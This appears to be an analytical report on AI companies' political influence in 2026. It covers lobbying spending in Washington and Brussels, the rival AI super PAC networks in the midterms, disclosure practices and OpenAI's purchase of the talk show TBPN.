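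Anthropic's lobbying spending rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the same period. It had spent nearly $3 million in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

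POGO estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. This implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two sources probably count different filings, so comparing one's total with the other's is not a reliable way to measure growth in spending. Meta again spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

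These sums are tiny for the companies that pay them. OpenAI's revenue in the spring was $2 billion a month, or $1.02 million about every 22 minutes. It could afford far more lobbyists, so the number of useful people and meetings probably limits its lobbying more than cost does.

The subjects listed in the filings also suggest that not all this money went towards shaping AI regulation. In the first quarter Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among the topics it had raised with lawmakers. Part of its record spending therefore went on defending its own business with the government. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. The quarter ended six days before OpenAI published its paper, so the filing cannot show whether the company lobbied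 for the paper's ideas.

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which report their spending separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbying spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million of federal lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and the leading trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Established companies account for most of this total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about a seventh.

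### The 3,500 lobbyists

The most quoted figure on AI lobbying, which AFP also used, comes from the consumer group Public Citizen. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active in 2025, or 26%, had worked on AI issues. They searched disclosure filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms, and counted every lobbyist with at least one mention during the year.

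A hospital's lobbyist who raised AI once and spent the rest of the year on Medicare would therefore count the same as someone who lobbied on AI full time. The researchers acknowledge that the people in their analysis work on many issues. Software and services companies account for only 30% of the AI lobbying by corporate clients. The roughly 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists include the American Hospital Association and Netflix, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

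The number of AI lobbyists grew by 168% between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of federal lobbyists grew by 8%. Most of the rise in AI lobbyists probably came from existing lobbyists adding AI to their work as the technology spread into their clients' industries, rather than from new lobbyists working for AI companies.

Some lobbyists work against AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against these developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A society representing songwriters and publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. This is strong evidence that business has far more representation than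 unions, universities and campaigners. But not all of the 82% represents AI developers, because record labels also count as businesses.

The count would also leave out a company that lobbied about data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on its form. Consultants who represent data centre companies in the rule-making of regional electricity markets would not appear either, because the disclosure law does not cover that work.

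Spending on AI lobbying is also hard to measure. Bloomberg Government searched filings for a long list of keywords, including "big data" and "robotics", and found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Filings do not divide fees by issue, so if a client paid a firm $50,000 to lobby on AI, taxes and trade, the total could include all $50,000. But the total leaves out filings that companies made for their own in-house lobbyists. It is therefore unclear whether it overstates or understates overall spending on AI lobbying.

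These figures do not measure what lobbyists achieved. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but they do not trace any failed bill to it. In the year they studied, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that large technology companies wanted. Congress passes very little legislation, and this has blocked the industry's requests as well as its opponents'.

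### OpenAI's new lobbyists

On 10 April, four days after OpenAI published its paper, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. The article described OpenAI's approach as aggressive, global and modelled on political campaigns. The company faced disputes over data centres and their energy use, and the White House had published its recommendations for a national AI law three weeks earlier. Companies usually take longer than three weeks to recruit executives, so OpenAI had probably decided to expand its lobbying team before it saw those recommendations.

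In September OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then ran Amazon's public policy in New York, took charge of the Northeast. Her region includes New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect in January. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House and then for Meta, took charge of the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had spent more than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy, took on state cyber defence.

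Curi connects the hires to a wave of state AI legislation, but not to any particular bill. The hires fit OpenAI's "reverse federalism" strategy, which requires staff who know the state legislatures. The company also needs allies in both parties, and the subsidy theory suggests why it would hire people those allies already trust. Schumer's father leads the Democrats in the US Senate, though her own job concerns state policy.

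According to Curi, OpenAI has already influenced the transparency laws of California and New York, but she does not identify any provision that changed as a result. The company's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom shows that it tried to influence California's law, but not that it succeeded.

### How much the industry spends in Brussels

Public estimates of technology lobbying in Europe come mostly from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which want tighter limits on corporate influence. In October 2025 they estimated that the industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives earlier totals of €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023.

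The groups add up the lobbying spending that companies and trade associations declare in the EU's Transparency Register. Many declare a range, and the groups use the bottom of it, according to the German news report *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Meta, for example, declares more than €10 million and is counted as €10 million. The total should therefore be a low estimate, as long as the declarations are honest.

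The EU lobbying total covers the whole technology industry and every subject it lobbies on, including privacy, telecoms and online shopping. The ten biggest spenders account for €49 million, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). They include the phone company Telefónica and the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. AI was the most lobbied technology subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), but the register does not show how much of the money was spent on AI lobbying.

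Some of the growth may come from better registration. In 2025, 4,112 organisations from all sectors joined the register, compared with hundreds in a typical earlier year. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* attributes this largely to new transparency requirements. But new registrations cannot explain the budget increases at established companies. Kroet reports that Amazon's budget grew by more than €4 million in two years.

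A newer report by the same groups, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), gives a figure of €73 million. That figure covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million, so it does not mean that spending halved. Entries in the register receive little checking, and the researchers removed 16 organisations across all sectors because their declared spending looked implausibly high.

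The campaign groups estimate that the industry has the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That is more than the European Parliament's 720 members. Two people who each lobby half the time would count as one in this estimate, but Public Citizen would count both, so we can't use these figures to tell whether AI companies have more lobbyists in Washington or in Brussels.

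### Mistral, OpenAI and the AI Act

Mistral took a 22-point plan to Brussels that, like OpenAI's paper, gave officials a list of ready-made ideas. Mistral has an advantage over OpenAI there because the European Commission wants the EU to depend less on American technology, and Mistral can argue that helping it serves that goal. On regulation, however, Mistral has wanted some of the same things as American companies. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among dozens of European executives who asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years.

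OpenAI was lobbying over the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In a 2022 paper for European officials, it argued that a general-purpose model should count as high-risk only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose. The final law instead set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments to OpenAI's, so it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one company.

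In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The legal duties would have applied to OpenAI anyway, but signing committed it to more detailed safety procedures than the law specifies. Signing was also useful to OpenAI in California, because its letter to Newsom a month later proposed that the state accept the code as compliance.

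The larger dispute in 2025 was over the Act's timetable, which companies wanted to delay. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, and rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were to follow in August 2026. In October the Commission said it was not considering a pause, as Kroet reported. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, in some cases until December 2027. The Parliament and the Council kept a postponement in the provisional deal they reached in May 2026.

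The companies therefore got much of the delay they had asked for. The delay helps businesses that sell or use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions more directly than it helps frontier developers, whose duties for their models remained in place. According to LobbyControl, Meta wrote in a paper for Ireland's coming presidency of the Council that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a pause on implementing further digital laws.

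The best evidence of the industry's influence comes from how the Commission prepared its proposal. It held five workshops to test the rules against practical experience, and 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society. The campaign groups also compared the package with the industry's requests and found that it followed them closely. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre publicised this finding.

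Similar wording is weaker evidence of corporate influence than it looks, because companies were not the only ones asking for change. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the AI Act in a report to the Commission in September 2024. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were also running late, so companies would have had to comply with rules before they knew exactly how. Officials could have favoured a delay for that reason alone, without any lobbying. The workshops probably affected the details of the proposal more than the decision to delay.

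American pressure was another cause, and companies contributed to it. In February 2025 the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Mark Zuckerberg asked US senators to push back against the EU's Digital Services Act. The Brussels lobbying register would not include a meeting in Washington, even one intended to change European law.

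The industry has also suffered defeats in Brussels. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* describes a "torrent of lobby activity" by technology companies against the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The EU adopted both laws in 2022, even though the companies were already rich. By 2025, Parliament was more right-wing and the Commission wanted to cut regulation. The companies' lobbying worked better once more officials agreed with it, roughly as the subsidy theory would predict.

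### Washington and Brussels compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to register | Legal requirement with civil and criminal penalties | No binding law, but many officials will only meet registered lobbyists |
| Money | A total for each quarter | A yearly figure, often a range |
| Subjects | Issues and bills, with no cost for each | Laws and policies, with no cost for each |
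| Meetings | Which chambers and agencies a lobbyist contacted | Many individual meetings with commissioners, senior officials and members of Parliament |

US lobbying disclosure gives better information about money, while the European system gives better information about meetings. In 2025, companies accounted for 40% of lobbyists' meetings with European commissioners' closest staff, business associations for 29% and non-governmental organisations for 16%, according to figures that LobbyControl cites. Nobody could calculate the same shares for the US Congress. But the European system relies more on voluntary compliance. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, complains in *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026) that the register is not legally mandatory and carries no effective sanctions.

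The greatest difference is in election money. When Hall and Deardorff wrote in 2006, interest groups spent more on lobbying Congress than on congressional campaigns. AI companies, their executives and their investors have reversed this. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that they gave more than $180 million in political donations before the 2026 midterms. That is over 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Companies have no comparable way to spend on elections in Europe, where national laws govern campaign finance and some countries, including France, ban corporate donations.

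Personal access to political leaders matters in both the United States and Europe. Charles Thibout, the Strasbourg political scientist, pointed Rojas to the technology executives at Trump's inauguration and to Mensch's friendship with Macron. In the EU, a company that persuades a large country's president also gains an ally in negotiations over legislation, because national governments vote on EU laws in the Council. An American president can sign or veto a bill, but a company that wants a new law still needs Congress to pass it.

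Thibout adds that politicians want these friendships too, partly because AI companies may invest in their regions. A promised data centre can be worth billions, but it won't appear in either country's lobbying register. Such promises also make influence harder to identify, because a leader who supports a company in the hope of winning jobs may be doing what voters want.

### Expertise and wealth

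Companies argue that legislators need their technical knowledge. AI changes quickly, and the company that builds a frontier model is the first to know much of what matters about it, such as how it behaved in tests before release. Without that knowledge, legislators may require tests that do not work or miss a danger that engineers consider obvious. Ian Kalin, TurbineOne's chief executive, told Bloomberg Government that some people in government still do not know the difference between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. He was explaining why his company needed "expert guides" to Washington, but his remark also suggests that legislators have much to learn.

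Margarida Silva of SOMO told Rojas that she objects to what companies' concentrated wealth lets them do with their knowledge, though she does not dispute that they know more.

Current spending only partly supports her argument. The largest technology lobbies in Brussels declare spending of €73 million a year, just 9% more than the €66.75 million declared by the largest financial lobbies. The technology companies' wealth matters more because they could spend far more than they do now. If OpenAI increased its US lobbying tenfold, less than four hours' revenue would still cover three months of it. A university or charity that disagreed with the company could not match that spending, however good its research was.

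Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, goes further than Silva. He told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since POGO's own report notes that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and listed AI safety standards among its main lobbying subjects in the second. Its filings do not show which standards it asked for, so the main reason to think it wanted stricter ones is its public support for regulation.

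Governments can use companies' knowledge without depending on their lobbyists by requiring developers to hand over test results and employing enough specialists to check them. A well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which OpenAI has proposed, would help. Independent specialists would also answer part of Lessig's objection, because a legislator who wanted to tax AI companies or limit how fast they develop new models could get expert help that no company has a reason to offer.

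## Election spending by AI companies and their backers

The AI industry's backers spent money in the 2026 midterms to try to change who was elected and to make other legislators worry that they could be targeted too. They used a kind of super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had developed for the previous election.

### The Fairshake model

Super PACs spend most of their money on advertisements for or against candidates. This spending can help an industry's allies win, but no industry can afford to decide hundreds of races. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, spent $37.6 million on the 2026 elections. Split equally among the 435 House seats, that would have been about $86,000 each, too little to matter in most races.

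If a network spends $8 million against one legislator who wrote an AI bill, it may deter others from writing one without having to spend more money against each of them. But this works only if legislators know why the network chose its target and believe the network could defeat them too.

In 2024, Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, supported friendly candidates from both parties and spent very large sums attacking a few opponents. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky credits Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, with setting up Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar groups, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple each added $40 million to $50 million.

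When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to ordinary money, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Republicans had also won the White House and both chambers, so the law may have passed for other reasons. Emilie Choi of Coinbase told Lapowsky that Lehane "helped us flip DC on its head", but she is not a neutral source because Lehane sits on Coinbase's board.

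### The two AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Lapowsky reports that its founders modelled it on Fairshake and got input from Lehane. Public First followed some months later to oppose it. The figures in the table come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracking project. The Public First figures appear to date from the summer.

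| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Largest gifts from named people | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, $999,900 |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
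| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The networks disagree mainly over preemption. Leading the Future wants preemption alongside light national rules. Anthropic supports Public First because it wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes them.

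Both networks announced much more money than their super PACs had reported. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Nine days later, AFP put its fund at $100 million, roughly the sum at its launch. Two months later, the public radio station WYSU (2026) put the amount raised at just over $75 million. The $140 million total probably includes pledges and money for the nonprofit, which the public cannot check. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

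It is unclear which side had spent more by then. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $28 million from groups that favour AI safety rules and $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an independent tracker, listed $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for Public First. Fortune's figure for the safety side probably includes groups outside Public First. By either count, AFP described a pro-industry fund in the midterms but left out an opponent of similar size.

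Leading the Future's advertisements often had little to do with AI. In Illinois's March primaries, AI and crypto groups rarely mentioned either technology in their ads, according to a story in Fortune (2026). This makes sense because voters may care more about immigration or prices, while legislators who follow the industry will understand why a candidate became a target. In October the network began a more direct campaign through a new committee, Building the Future, which supported candidates who favour data centres.

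Public First says it represents the public's wish for AI safeguards. Its Republican arm spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, who later became the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. The group may have been rewarding a view she already held, which would fit Hall and Deardorff's argument that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them.

### OpenAI's distance from Leading the Future

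OpenAI says it is not getting involved in the midterms, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in what they call a "personal capacity". When Lapowsky asked OpenAI about the network, the company referred her to the super PAC, which did not answer. The Information had reported that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC.

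The tracker lists the Brockmans as donors and shows no gift from OpenAI, so the company's statement is accurate about its own money. The statement is less convincing about influence, because Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and owes much of his wealth to the company, and an executive who sets OpenAI's political strategy reportedly advises the group Brockman funds. A legislator deciding whether to oppose OpenAI would reasonably treat the network's money as a warning.

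AFP's story also mentioned gifts by Altman and Brockman to Donald Trump, though neither gift went to his campaign. Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and OpenAI told Lapowsky that this gift was also personal. Altman's known gift was $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

Other companies have their own committees. Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere, according to the Brennan Center. The independent tracker had recorded only $1.9 million of campaign spending by Meta's groups by 22 June, so much of the money may have been unspent or spent in ways the tracker did not capture. Anthropic registered an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, three days before OpenAI published its paper. Each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year, and it may donate directly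 to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### The Bores race

Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target about a year before the midterms. Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. He told Lapowsky that the group announced its target so early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

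The network's ads accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Bores once ran the US government business of Palantir, a data company that works for ICE, the federal immigration agency. He says he left because of the company's contract with the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

The RAISE Act had become less controversial by then. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53 before signing it in December 2025, and Lehane praised her for it. OpenAI backed the law in its June agenda, the same month that a network that got a large part of its funds from Brockman, OpenAI's president, finished an $8.2 million campaign against the law's author.

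Public First defended Bores with even more money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, or 42% of their spending on the year's primaries. In November, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put Public First's share somewhat higher, at about $15 million. Bores also had help from DREAM NYC, a super PAC whose close ties to his campaign led a watchdog to raise concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer.

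Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The result suited Leading the Future because it kept Bores, who wrote a prominent AI law, out of Congress. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject regulation. When asked about the defeat, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

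Nathan Calvin of Encode thought this silence was revealing. He argued that a backlash against the ads had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Losing campaigns often make such claims, and Calvin's can't be tested without knowing how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race. Bores lost, and Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune that Bores's supporters had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation.

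Leading the Future got the outcome it wanted in this race even though its rival, Public First, outspent it by at least $5 million. The amount each group spent therefore does not explain the result.

The campaign had mixed results at best as a warning to other politicians. The day after the New York primary, Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had won his race for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. The proposals that members of Congress put forward by December were stricter than the law that had made Bores a target.

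### How success rates mislead

Democrats won control of Congress in November. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and were on course for at least 258 House seats, according to Friedman's (2026) *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, which cites NBC's projection. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports.

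A political group can nearly always produce an impressive success rate because it chooses its own races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examines Fairshake's claim that it backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. He groups the races by how close independent forecasters expected them to be. Races rated "toss-up" or "lean" count as competitive, while those rated "likely" or "solid" already have a favourite (White, *Election results*).

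By White's count, which differs slightly from Fairshake's, the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Its most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. Legislators who had feared Fairshake since Brown's defeat in 2024 now have less reason to.

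The AI networks' win rates also depend on how competitive their races were. Public First won 10 of its 17 races, or 59%, which is far below Fairshake's 92% but close to Fairshake's record in competitive races. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 25 of its 28 candidates winning their primaries by July, according to the CNBC article. The network was already telling Fox News about its "recent success", but many of those candidates might have won without its support.

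By late October, Leading the Future had spent money in only one competitive general-election contest, in South Carolina. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". This was one of the network's two largest efforts of the year; the other, against Bores, succeeded. White found that most of the money AI and crypto super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

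Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Half of Leading the Future's spending went to help Republicans, and no advertising strategy could have protected all of them in a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas. A candidate's win or loss also does not prove whether spending affected the race. Graham, for example, might have lost by more without the $4.8 million.

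There is better evidence that association with AI money had become a liability. The campaign group Tech Oversight, which wants stricter rules for large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding the industry to account. From 2020 to 2024 it had found two such ads. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) cites an ad attacking Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, for her support from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had helped Buckhout win her primary, so her opponents could use that support against her in the general election. Campaigns test such messages before paying to broadcast them, although they can still misjudge what persuades people. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that opposition to data centres influenced several important races.

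### Late spending and the Delaware companies

Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that the two networks had largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his findings, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all in the last few days.

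Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. Sledge also cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, paid for the poll. People often overstate how much one fact would change their vote, but even a much smaller effect could make a candidate lose a close race. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

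Public opinion may be only part of the explanation. A network that wants allies in both parties risks alienating one if it helps the other win the House, a risk it avoids by spending on safe seats. Sledge suggests in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may have been "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes stop a bill. If he is right, the general election went less badly for Leading the Future than its defeat in South Carolina suggests, because its allies in safe seats will still be in office when Congress votes on preemption.

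Sledge also reported that Leading the Future had paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Summit Ridge and Lantern supposedly supplied a wide range of services, including advertising and consulting.

Campaign Legal Center had already complained about the arrangement to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises the complaint, filed on 5 May. By that date Think Big had paid 96.8% of its money to Lantern, and American Mission had paid 94.4% to Summit Ridge. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the group adds that both companies were formed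 on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying millions of dollars of ads. It believes the companies pass the money on to established firms, whose names the law requires the super PACs to disclose.

The arrangement hides who received the money but not who gave it. A consultant might want that secrecy because working for an unpopular industry, or for both parties at once, could drive away other clients. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment, but it had earlier told Wired that its methods were legal. No one has established that it broke the law, and the commission does not have enough members to act on the complaint, so there may be no ruling for some time. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but anyone can check the payments in public filings.

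### Disclosure and self-interest on both sides

Public First is less open about some of its donors than its opponent, Leading the Future. Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofit Public First Action does not have to, and it has given money to the network's super PACs. Transformer calculated that those super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, although its own nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that the use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but Public First lists transparency as its first demand of AI companies, so it has an obvious reason to disclose more than is usual.

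Even donors who must be named may not be publicly known until after a vote. Amodei gave $1 million in May, and the public learned of it from filings released in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). By then, New Yorkers had voted in the primary between Bores and Lasher. Four other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.1 million in the second week of June, about two weeks before that primary. Public First followed the reporting schedule, which allows donations made before a vote to be disclosed after it.

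These were personal gifts, as the Brockmans' were, so it would be inconsistent to count Greg Brockman's money as OpenAI's influence and ignore what Amodei and his staff gave. Anthropic itself also gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Early coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the first gift as support for candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

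That restriction covers only the company's own donation, which can still free other donors' money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then gives $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can move the full $40 million to elections, doubling its election spending without using any of the company's money. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened at Public First Action, because its other donors and internal budget are private.

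Both networks' funders also stand to gain from the policies they promote. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and lighter rules would reduce those companies' costs. In February Anthropic (2026) denied that its policy aims were for its benefit "as an AI developer" and said they would bring it more scrutiny, as several of them would. In July it called for independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties and a government power to block the models' release, all of which could cost it money.

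But Anthropic wants both export controls and action against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Those measures would mainly hurt its foreign rivals, so its denial of self-interest is too broad. Still, its agenda includes more measures that would constrain its largest funder than Leading the Future's does.

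## Media ownership, funded research and allied groups

US campaign advertisements have to say who paid for them, so voters can discount the message. People have less reason to discount a journalist, an economist or a children's charity, because they seem to have no stake in the outcome. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, relied on this when he defended the company's purchase of the talk show TBPN. He said in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) that the more independent such a show is, and the more people recognise it as independent, "the more effective it's going to be".

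A company can benefit from other people's credibility without telling them what to say. Suppose 20 economists study AI and jobs, and each publishes one honest paper a year. Ten use methods that tend to find large job losses, and the other ten use methods that tend to find small ones. If an AI company pays five of the second group to write one extra paper each, a legislator who reads everything will find 15 papers predicting small losses and ten predicting large ones, even though no economist has changed a conclusion.

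Funders can also influence research by choosing which questions to pay for. A funder that pays for research on retraining but not on market power will get honest answers about retraining and none about market power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the scientific findings directly. The best evidence that sponsorship matters comes from medicine, where drug trials paid for by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. Nobody can make that comparison yet for OpenAI's policy grants, because their first results are due in 2027.

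### TBPN

On 2 April 2026, four days before publishing its paper, OpenAI announced that it had bought the show TBPN. Jordi Hays and John Coogan present it live for three hours every weekday, mostly to people who work in technology. It had about 70,000 viewers per episode and roughly $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage is to own a newsroom*. Its eleven staff expected revenue of more than $30 million in 2026.

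The companies did not disclose the price, which the Financial Times put in the "low hundreds of millions". A price of $200 million would be 40 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, or about $2,900 per viewer. TBPN is winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, so OpenAI did not buy it for that revenue. In Gold and Stelter's *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*, Lehane would not comment on the Financial Times figure but said the show reached "an incredibly important audience" of developers, entrepreneurs and thought leaders.

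In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement protected this independence. But in the same announcement, OpenAI placed TBPN in its strategy organisation, where it reports to Lehane, and said TBPN's staff would help OpenAI with communications and marketing.

A contract can stop an owner from cancelling an interview, but it does much less to prevent self-censorship, which is the greater danger when the same people present the news and advise the company on its image. Closing the advertising business frees the presenters from other sponsors but leaves them dependent on OpenAI for their income. The Decoder concludes that the promises contradict each other. Lehane compared the deal to sponsored content and to sports teams' own channels, neither of which is a good example of independent journalism.

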